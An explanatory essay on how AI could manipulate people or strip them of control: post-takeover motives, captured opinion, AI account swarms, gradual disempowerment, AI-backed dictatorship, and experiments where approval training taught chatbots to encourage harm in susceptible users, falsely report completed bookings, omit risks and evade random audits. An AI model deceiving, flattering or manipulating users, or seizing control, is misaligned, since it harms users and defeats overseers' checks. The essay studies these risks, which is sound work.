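People's approval matters to AI companies, which train their chatbots partly on users' ratings and lose customers if people dislike the result. It can also help the AI system, because developers are less likely to retrain or withdraw a system that people like. An AI that nobody can switch off no longer needs approval to avoid this.

But if training leaves an AI wanting approval for its own sake, it may go on wanting it after a takeover, when it no longer needs it, much as people with plenty to eat still enjoy sweet food. It would then have a reason to keep something that approves of it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes predicts that the AI would use crude simulations of people that praise it around the clock. Living humans would be slower, need more resources and be harder to please. The AI would have a use for them only if its goal required real people, and it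 would then have a motive to alter their minds. Greenblatt thinks such goals are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on them would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the particular people now alive.

Emotion is useful because it changes what people do. When a bank's chatbot shames Dana, the plumber, into taking an expensive loan, the bank profits only because she signs. Fear can likewise make someone hand over a password, and affection can keep someone paying for a subscription or stop a worker from asking who gives the orders. Emotional influence could therefore be very valuable to an AI that still depended on people, and to the companies and governments that use AI now. It would lose its value to the AI once people's actions could no longer help or hinder its goals.

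Nobody has found a way to extract emotion, store it or run a machine on it, though some people imagine that an AI might harvest it. An emotion is a pattern of activity in a brain and body, and the energy it uses is already part of the 100 watts. An AI can collect data about emotions, such as which messages make a lonely person reply, and those data are worth money. But data can be copied, so an AI that has learned the pattern doesn't have to keep anyone lonely to go on using it. New data would be worth gathering only while the AI still needed to influence people.

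Suffering could also be useful to an AI for extortion. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might threaten people to get something from another power that cares about them, just as a kidnapper exploits a family's love for the victim. People's ability to work, pay or vote would not matter. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, and it requires another power that cares about humanity and has something the AI wants. If it did happen, Greenblatt expects the results to be worse than death.

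## How people could lose control of their future without being killed

Human opinions, work and votes are a large part of what keeps people in charge, though an AI that already controlled everything would have little use for them. People could lose control through any of the three. Whoever runs the most persuasive machines could come to control opinion. Companies, media and governments that now depend on people could stop needing them. A ruler could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every government has needed so far. None of these scenarios requires anyone to die or an AI to seek power, but each depends on a series of predictions, at least one of which may be wrong.

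### Captured opinion

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, gave a detailed account of this scenario in 2021, drawing heavily on ideas from the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes found only mixed evidence that propaganda and advertising change minds, but thought that friends and partners probably have much more influence. No government or company can give every citizen a charismatic friend, because there aren't enough people. AI removes this limit, so it could have a large effect on opinion without being any more persuasive than a likeable person.

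Barnes described two products that might be enough to make people lose control of their future. One is a companion with which about half of its users have an emotional bond after some months. It influences their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, except that somebody else can choose the opinions. The other is an assistant that gives good answers to everyday questions, which users can check for themselves. About half of them come to trust it on questions they can't check, let it filter and summarise their news, and after a while find it hard to leave.

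Religions and political movements that urge their followers to convert others already tend to grow at the expense of those that don't. But they pass on their beliefs unreliably, because children drift away, converts lapse, and beliefs that clash badly with experience lose support. An AI tutor or companion that patiently taught the same doctrine for years would pass it on more reliably, and the doctrine's survival would depend less on whether it was true. To use invented numbers, a movement that keeps 70 per cent of its children in each generation has 17 per cent of its original members' descendants after five generations, while one that keeps 98 per cent has 90 per cent.

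This favours the ideologies that spread most aggressively. People who notice will want to protect their families from other people's AI, and the easiest way is to use an AI that lets in only their own side's material. Barnes thought this could end, in an extreme case, in stable authoritarianism or in completely isolated ideological groups that can no longer cooperate or correct each other's mistakes.

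Barnes also sketched how the following ten years might go. In the pessimistic version, companies facing new regulation have their AI companions tell users of their fear of being shut down. Authoritarian states run studies over several years to find out which AI school tutors best instil the official ideology. In the optimistic version, people ridicule the state's clumsy AI propaganda, and its AI tutors indoctrinate children no better than its schools already did. Much of the difference comes from whether anyone can train a system to change opinions over years, when data are scarce and results come slowly.

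Barnes guessed that the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as that from standard alignment failure, in which powerful AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend. The two overlap, and Barnes suggested that about a quarter of the futures that resemble alignment failure might involve society-wide persuasion. Persuasion is a separate problem only if it becomes powerful well before AI systems can make long-range plans of their own. Barnes thought the gap might be several years, because a system can learn persuasion from short conversations with quick feedback. It may be shorter, since developers now train the same models both to converse and to carry out long tasks.

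Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, accepted most of Barnes's argument but thought it relied too much on exotic technology. In Kokotajlo's version, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper by letting one censor do work that used to take hundreds of people or more. It also makes propaganda twice as effective. If each weekly hour of slanted material moved its audience 2 percentile points along the political spectrum in 2020, and better tools raise this to 4, someone who spends five hours a week on it moves 20 points instead of 10. Ideologies that have the new tools gain followers from those that don't, and become more dogmatic.

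These numbers are illustrative, and Kokotajlo wanted researchers to measure how the cost of censorship and the effect of propaganda had changed over time. But this version is more believable than Barnes's because it only requires existing methods to get cheaper and better. It also supports a weaker conclusion. A more dogmatic world would be dangerous, but people could still recover from it.

### Swarms and false majorities

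People also judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so a manipulator can influence them by making an opinion look more popular than it is. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to the replies they get. The accounts could operate across several platforms with little human supervision.

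Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a similar campaign with human staff in 2016. One per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of its content, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes some of the limits on such campaigns. One operator could run thousands of personas, each using the slang of the community it has joined, and test a huge number of messages to see which work. The personas could stay for years and shift a community's language, sense of identity and views.

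The harm to collective judgement does not depend on anyone believing a particular lie. A crowd's average guess can beat an expert's because individual errors cancel out, but they only cancel if people make them independently. If $n$ people each make errors of typical size $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}.$$

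If 1,000 people estimate a quantity with a typical error of 20, and their errors are independent, their average is off by about 0.6. If a swarm pushes all their estimates slightly in the same direction, producing a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the average is off by about 6.3, which is no more accurate than the average of ten independent people.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and describe some forces that would limit them. People may move to private groups or rely more on professional journalism. Platforms lose money if users leave in disgust, but that only gives them a reason to keep the number of fake accounts tolerable, not to remove them all. Exposing a swarm might not defeat it, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones. Swarms therefore seem better suited to destroying trust than to giving a population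 one lasting shared belief. That could still help an aspiring autocrat, because if enough people doubt the courts and the electoral commission, they may accept a postponed election.

The step from strong influence to permanent influence is the hardest to defend. Even if evolution has not made people too wary to be manipulated, and even if the effects measured in experiments last, persuaders compete. One company's assistant can contradict another's, and people can switch assistants. Barnes also noted that many strange beliefs mainly signal group membership, and that people may adopt such beliefs easily but rarely act on them.

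The best reply is that competition doesn't have to bring people back to the truth. If everyone chooses the assistant that flatters their side, competition produces the isolated groups that Barnes feared. But isolated groups have neighbours, some of their children leave, and some of their predictions fail in ways that an assistant cannot hide. A government that outlaws rival assistants can keep its people isolated for much longer. The authoritarian version of the scenario is therefore more durable, but largely because the government can ban things and punish people.

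### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions could also stop serving people without anyone manipulating their minds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, without a coordinated seizure of power. They start from the fact that these systems serve human interests fairly well today. This is partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because the systems need people to function and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

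Companies pay people because they need their work, and make things that people want because those people have wages to spend. If AI does nearly all the work for less, wages disappear, and what ordinary people want has much less effect on what companies make. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people might hand over control to AI without anyone planning it. In its scenario, a financial firm's AI trading system outcompetes human traders, so its rivals adopt one too. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had a better strategy. The AI is pursuing some measure of success, and people find that the measure doesn't quite match what is good for them only after they have come to depend on the AI.

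Culture has also depended on people to invent ideas, repeat them and live by them, so an idea that left its followers poor, childless or dead tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write songs and sermons, and one system can read what another has written and pass it on. A harmful idea could then keep spreading however badly its human followers were doing. 80,000 Hours gives an example of manipulation through culture, in which media companies use AI to make more addictive entertainment. This entertainment changes what people want and later becomes a tool for shaping their politics.

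States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens some leverage even where elections are weak. Rentier states live on oil or other natural resources rather than on taxing their people, so their rulers have less reason to bargain with the public, and many of these states have never become democracies. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax and AI systems did the state's work, every government would be in a similar position. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can evidently outlast the need that helped to create them, at least for some decades.

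The argument depends heavily on how these losses reinforce each other. Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would require a human to approve any decision to end someone's welfare payments. The companies that run the AI systems lobby against the law, and the government listens because most of its tax revenue comes from them. Many voters get their news from assistants made by the same companies, and have come to think of human approval as slow and unfair. The people who would lose their payments can't threaten to strike, since nobody employs them. Their loss of economic power has weakened their political power, and a change in culture has led many voters to see this as progress.

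Kulveit has compared many responses to this argument to a shell game. When warned that wages may disappear, people answer that the state will redistribute the money. When warned that the state may stop needing its citizens, they answer that democratic culture will restrain it, and when warned that culture may drift, they turn back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but none works if all three systems weaken at once and for the same reason.

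### Would owners, voters and loyal AI advisers keep control?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, made the most detailed objections. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that human wages may vanish but points out that people will still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition may drive those wages down to little more than running costs, because it is easy to make more AI workers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Davidson thinks this looks like a route to extreme inequality among humans rather than to the disempowerment of all of them.

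Kulveit replied that property and taxes only work if a state enforces them, so this answer relies more on the state just when the state has less reason to care about its citizens. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. But a co-author of Kulveit's pointed out that a worker who loses their savings today can keep earning, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments may starve if they lose them. Kulveit also warned that people might not control money collected in their names. For example, Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has very little say over what it collects or how the money is spent.

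Even secure ownership might not preserve influence over the long-term future. In an example from Christiano, AI systems with their own aims begin with 1 per cent of the world's resources and spend all of it on shaping the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs on this. The AI systems' share of the influence is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 9\%.$$

That is a ninefold increase, but Christiano thinks of it as a one-time advantage, not the start of the human share's fall to zero. Total disempowerment would require something that keeps shrinking that share.

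On culture, Davidson argues that people with money decide what sells, and that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit objected that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. As an example, Kulveit said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, by people with almost no economic power, influence right-wing political debate in America and even what Elon Musk thinks. Another participant was more hopeful, arguing that if AI can make content about as engaging as content can get, then even if only 1 per cent of it defends human interests, that content may be as engaging as the rest, and people will choose it if they prefer its message.

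Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the people at the top would lose power. Heads of government and of AI companies are few, can ask truthful AI advisers what is about to happen, and have every reason to coordinate if they learn they will lose control. Kulveit again cited the British monarchy in reply, since governments still do many things in the king's name. But the example is weaker than it looks, as another participant explained, because kings did not lose power simply by failing to notice. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne in a revolution, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this history. If AI systems took power this way, the result would look more like an ordinary takeover.

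A better reply is that leaders might understand the danger and still give up control. One of the paper's authors imagined leaders accepting a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases with what they leave behind. If some accept, the others may need to do the same to keep up. They would all be better off cooperating, but they would have to agree on how to share the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

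Whether aligned AI would prevent all this depends on whose wishes it follows. Davidson imagines everyone having an AI that represents their political interests, but Kulveit doubts that ordinary people will own the most powerful systems, since large companies and governments will build them. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, and if it serves the president personally, the republic is becoming a dictatorship. Even an AI loyal to an individual may not help if that person would rather not hear bad news or question their beliefs.

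Davidson concludes that every human could lose power even if alignment is solved, but that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That estimate seems about right for total disempowerment. The objections to disempowerment are much weaker for people who own nothing and hold no office, who are most of humanity. Davidson accepts that they could lose nearly all their influence.

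Davidson also tried to construct the best case for the other side, and manipulation plays a large part in it. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. People gain an advantage over their neighbours by giving their AI systems more freedom, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They avoid assistants that warn them about the long-term harm and prefer ones that flatter them. Those who insist on the truth use AI less, earn less, and own a smaller share of the world each year. Loyal advisers might not save people in this scenario, because customers choose the disloyal ones.

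### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out ordinary politics. In their scenario, each loss of control makes the next one easier, and hardly anyone fights back. But people who feel threatened organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than weavers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies' use of AI more tightly, so a loss of control in one place need not spread everywhere.

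The prospect of resistance is a serious problem for any claim that disempowerment will be smooth or global, but less so for the claim that it could happen. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines, and Jedlička expects AI to create supporters as well as opponents, because many people's jobs and savings will depend on it. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly and assume that a security apparatus strengthened by AI would keep it in check. Resistance to gradual disempowerment could therefore push a government towards permanent rule by force.

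### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

Dictators have always depended on other people. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces assembled to stop them held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The regime had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history, but the Stasi, its secret police, needed about 91,000 full-time staff and even more informers to watch 16 million people. Any of these staff and informers could have doubts, talk to their families, or decide not to turn up.

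AI could remove this dependence in stages. Software can already read messages and recognise faces, and as it improves, a government could identify potential organisers before they act. China's government has relied on people to write much of its online propaganda, estimated at around 500 million social media posts a year. Language models could write those posts far more cheaply. Automated weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Once AI did most of the productive work, strikes and tax revolts would lose their force too. The ruler would still need people to control the machines, but might need only a few dozen instead of hundreds of thousands.

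Such a regime could manipulate its subjects, but it wouldn't have to. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how people censor themselves when they think they may be watched, whether or not anyone is watching. Someone who keeps quiet for fear of arrest may have accurate beliefs about the government. Likewise, everyone in the society Scott Alexander describes hates the rules but enforces them anyway. But propaganda makes a dictatorship easier to run, because people who believe it need less watching.

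People in democracies could also lose control of their future. Kasirzadeh cites the Greek phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians and Poland's use of Pegasus spyware against activists, and describes a cycle in which a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Davidson distinguishes a slow concentration of power, in which elites let markets and competition weaken everyone else, from a coup, in which a small group deliberately uses AI to seize power. Davidson worries more about coups because they could concentrate power even further.

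Explaining how such a regime could become strong is much easier than explaining how it could last for ever. If it has a 3 per cent chance of falling in any given year, its chance of surviving a century is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5 per cent. If AI cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, its chance of surviving a century rises to 90 per cent, but its chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000. If the yearly risk stays fixed, however small it is, the regime eventually falls. Lock-in, where nobody can change the regime from within, therefore requires the risk to keep falling towards zero.

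Several things could stop it from falling that far. The ruler will die, and the heirs may fight over whose orders the machines should follow. Foreign rivals may be stronger. The machines may also stop obeying, which would turn the dictatorship into an AI takeover. Long before any of this, the generals and police chiefs may see that they are about to become unnecessary and act against the ruler while they still can.

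Defenders of the argument can answer some of these points. A ruler can replace people gradually, beginning with censors and analysts and leaving the riot police until last, so that at each stage those who could still object are fewer and have less support. AI could also solve the problem of succession, because a system that preserved the founder's instructions and enforced them on every later leader would never age or depart from them. The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Unless one regime rules the world, or all the powerful states become dictatorships of this kind, a free country can still defeat the dictatorship, outcompete it or show its people another way to live. A single country could suffer terribly for centuries without the catastrophe being existential. The argument also assumes that the ruler's engineers have solved alignment well enough for the machines to obey,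 whereas many arguments about AI risk are based on alignment not having been solved.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from different AI systems gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since individual emissions hardly matter but together they may do irreversible damage.

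Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and years of deepfakes and targeted propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Manipulation wears down trust before the blackout, as in Bales's example of an attack on a power grid.

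Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But COVID-19 is better evidence that shocks spread fast than that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years. The same connections that spread the virus also delivered the vaccines. Jedlička makes a related complaint, that feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse.

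Captured opinion is accumulative in Kasirzadeh's sense, because it makes other disasters harder to survive. Gradual disempowerment also accumulates, but it need not involve a triggering event or a collapse. The electricity could stay on and the economy could keep growing while people gradually lost all influence over both, so a warning system that looked for crises might miss it. A dictatorship could arise through years of expanding surveillance or through a sudden coup. The coup does not quite fit Kasirzadeh's definition of a decisive catastrophe, which involves a superintelligence pursuing its own goals, but it would leave people just as little time to respond.

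| Scenario | Does it need manipulation? | Does it need misaligned AI? | How could it end in extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured opinion | Yes, or heavy censorship | No, AI that obeys its owner is enough | Indirectly, if a misled or divided public mishandles another danger |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, but manipulation would speed it up | Disputed | Machines take the land and energy that people live on |
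| Permanent dictatorship | No, fear and force can be enough | No, it needs AI that obeys the ruler | Through war, or if the ruler loses control of the AI |

The dispute over misalignment is partly about what the word means. Kulveit calls an AI aligned, roughly, if it does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks AIs aligned in this sense could still disempower everyone, while Davidson thinks such AIs would give people enough warning and help to prevent it. If an AI counted as aligned only when it served the interests of humanity as a whole, nearly every case of gradual disempowerment would be a case of misalignment.

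Gradual disempowerment has the most direct route to extinction. 80,000 Hours describes extinction as the extreme case, and Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst outcome to "cattle in an industrial farm". Farmers feed cattle because cattle are useful, but people with no economic value and no political power would depend entirely on others' goodwill for food and land, like the people in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario who starve when solar panels replace farms. Davidson thinks people's strong instinct to stay alive would stop things from going that far while they still had money to spend, so the danger is greatest after they have also lost their property and legal protection.

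A dictator has more reason than a misaligned AI to keep at least some people alive, such as family and supporters. But a ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have no practical reason to keep the rest alive. The ruler would also have handed the police, the army and the economy to AI systems, and removed everyone who could have overruled the ruler. If those systems turned out to be misaligned, they would already control nearly everything they needed to take over.

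## How training for approval can teach an AI to manipulate

In most of the scenarios so far, people deliberately use AI to manipulate others. A chatbot could also learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, because developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and manipulation is one way to get approval. Several experiments have produced this result with simulated users. The evidence from real users is much less alarming, showing flattery and some odd habits, but it comes from product launches rather than tests for manipulation.

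### From ratings to rewards

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People can't score millions of answers, so developers collect a smaller set of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The judgements may come from paid raters who compare two answers, or from users who tap a thumbs-up.

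A chatbot trained on human ratings can raise its score by giving better answers. It can also raise its score by telling raters what they already believe, hiding a mistake they can't check, or changing the raters so that they approve more easily. Training uses only the score, so it reinforces whichever of these works.

Telling people what they already believe is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. In an idealised version of the training, the chance of an answer $y$ afterwards is

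$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its chance beforehand, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes. To use invented numbers, suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers score one point more than corrections. With $\beta = 1$, the model ends up agreeing 40 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 3$, 83 per cent. A model that had agreed only 0.1 per cent of the time would reach just 2 per cent even with $\beta = 3$, so a model that is confident of the facts is fairly well protected.

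Agreeing answers might score higher because raters like supportive answers or share the user's mistake. To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. So training on approval often makes a model more truthful, and its overall sycophancy depends on the mix of questions.

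The remedy they derive is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. In the invented example, a penalty of one point would keep the rate at 20 per cent. But this needs software that can reliably detect agreement with a false belief, which is hard when an answer agrees by leaving something out.

### When the AI can change the person who rates it

Shapira's analysis treats raters' preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning has a situation $s$, an action $a$ that leads to a new situation, and one reward function $R$ that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions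 can change $\theta$ as well as $s$. If the person scores each round according to their state of mind at the time, the total over $H$ rounds is

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximising it.

Suppose Maya is writing a novel and shows a chatbot three chapters, one at a time. If the chatbot comments honestly, she rates each reply 6, for a total of 18. If it flatters her instead, she rates the first reply 7 because praise is pleasant. By the second chapter she has come to want praise, so she rates the second and third replies 9, for a total of 25. But if she had thought carefully beforehand about what she wanted from a reader, she would have rated each flattering reply only 3, for a total of 9.

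The chatbot's best policy depends on which of Maya's preferences the developer counts. To determine her final preferences, assume that honest comments don't change her standards, while flattery leaves her thinking that all three flattering replies deserved a 9.

| Whose judgement counts in every round | Honest comments | Flattery | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya as she is in that round | 18 | 25 | Flattery |
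| Maya's original, considered standards | 18 | 9 | Honest comments |
| Maya as she is at the end | 18 | 27 | Flattery |

Developers would get the right answer here by using Maya's original standards, but only because those standards were good. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his original preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking people again later doesn't necessarily help. If the developer surveyed Maya after the third chapter and treated her answers as her fixed preferences, the chatbot would flatter her indefinitely.

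Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into writing poetry. He hates the life, but the AI keeps him in it because his earlier self wanted it.

Final preferences have the opposite problem, because any influence that succeeds counts as good when judged by them. Yet they are sometimes the right ones to use. Suppose Maya had asked for light music and the chatbot had played her opera, which she thought she disliked. She might rate the three rounds 7, 9 and 9, though by her original standards she might have rated each one 3. These numbers are the same as for flattery, but most people would say that the chatbot had done her a favour. Because the ratings don't distinguish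 the two cases, a developer has to judge separately how her preferences changed and whether the new ones are good for her.

Looking only one round ahead doesn't reliably prevent manipulation either. A chatbot that did so would still flatter Maya, since the flattering reply earns 7 and the honest one 6. If the first flattering reply had earned 5, a chatbot that looked one round ahead would be honest, while one that looked three rounds ahead would flatter her for a total of 23. Clickbait, by contrast, wins the next click but loses the site its users' trust, so a system that plans further ahead has reason to avoid it.

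Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each. The most cautious allows the AI to influence a person only if every version of that person the AI could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. In many cases the AI could pass this test only by doing nothing, so the test would rule out a lot of good teaching. Later work still requires a value judgement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that once a model includes changing preferences, developers must state which changes count as improvements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that they also need to know what caused a change, because an AI should follow a view someone reached by deliberating but perhaps not one that just fluctuates.

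The three-round example exaggerates the danger from the most common kind of training. A paid rater usually reads only one conversation, so training rewards a model for whatever sways the rater's verdict on the current answer, but not for changing what that rater will want next month. The incentive to reshape people over time becomes serious when a company trains on the same users' later reactions, such as whether they come back.

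### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would discover harmful ways to win approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a score. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations that scored best and away from those that scored worst, then repeated the process with the new version. They used four settings:

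- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good time and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
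- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too. The advice setting comes closest to Carroll's theory, because the chatbot gains approval by changing what the user does and, as a result, how the user feels. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly exploits wishes and opinions that users already have.

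In the first therapy experiments, every user rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers then made only some users susceptible and gave them background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice, so a company that checked a random sample of conversations would see almost nothing wrong. The chatbot still did this when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

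Two remedies had limited success. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

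The researchers also asked trained models to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This is weak evidence about the models' motives, because such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. But these justifications make it harder to catch manipulation by reading a model's reasoning.

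### When the chatbot can't tell users apart

A later experiment suggests that targeting depends on what the chatbot knows about its users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be empathetic, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and the community votes on whether they were at fault.

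The original model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. After training, this rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, and did not rise when there were none. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it was more likely to side with all of them, including people who asked it to say if they were in the wrong. Among at-fault posters, the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked for honesty and by 13 for those who made no request.

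When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the model in Williams's experiment. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other at-fault posters. Together the two experiments suggest that approval training makes a model behave slightly badly towards everyone when users look alike, and worse towards a few when it can identify them. Features that let a chatbot remember its users would make the second outcome more likely. As in Williams's experiment, the standard sycophancy tests did not detect the change.

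El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when models competed for simulated audiences. Training that raised a model's sales by 6.3 per cent came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The models did this even when instructed to stay truthful.

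### What simulated users cannot establish

A simulated user is a language model that follows a description of a person. When the description makes it reward flattery, these experiments show convincingly that an AI trained for its approval learns to find and exploit this weakness. They can't show how many real people have the weakness. The 2 per cent in Williams's experiment was a setting the researchers chose, not an estimate of the share in the real population.

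Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of users gives such feedback, and some surely do. But the training data must also include enough ratings from that minority, and the model must be able to distinguish its members from other users. The simulated users gave clear feedback, and their background descriptions made them easy to tell apart, whereas real users rarely rate anything and do so for many reasons.

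We can learn even less about lasting change from simulations. A simulated user has no friends who might object to the chatbot's advice, no hangover the next morning, and no chance to grow suspicious over several months. Its preferences change only in ways determined by its designers or the underlying model, so it can't show whether praise makes people want more praise, as it does in Maya's case, or whether they get tired of it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), argues that manipulation succeeds only if a human being changes their view, so tests of success need human participants.

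### Approval from real users

Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training with the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart, and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

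The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7 per cent more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye too often, sometimes writing "bye" in message after message. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent.

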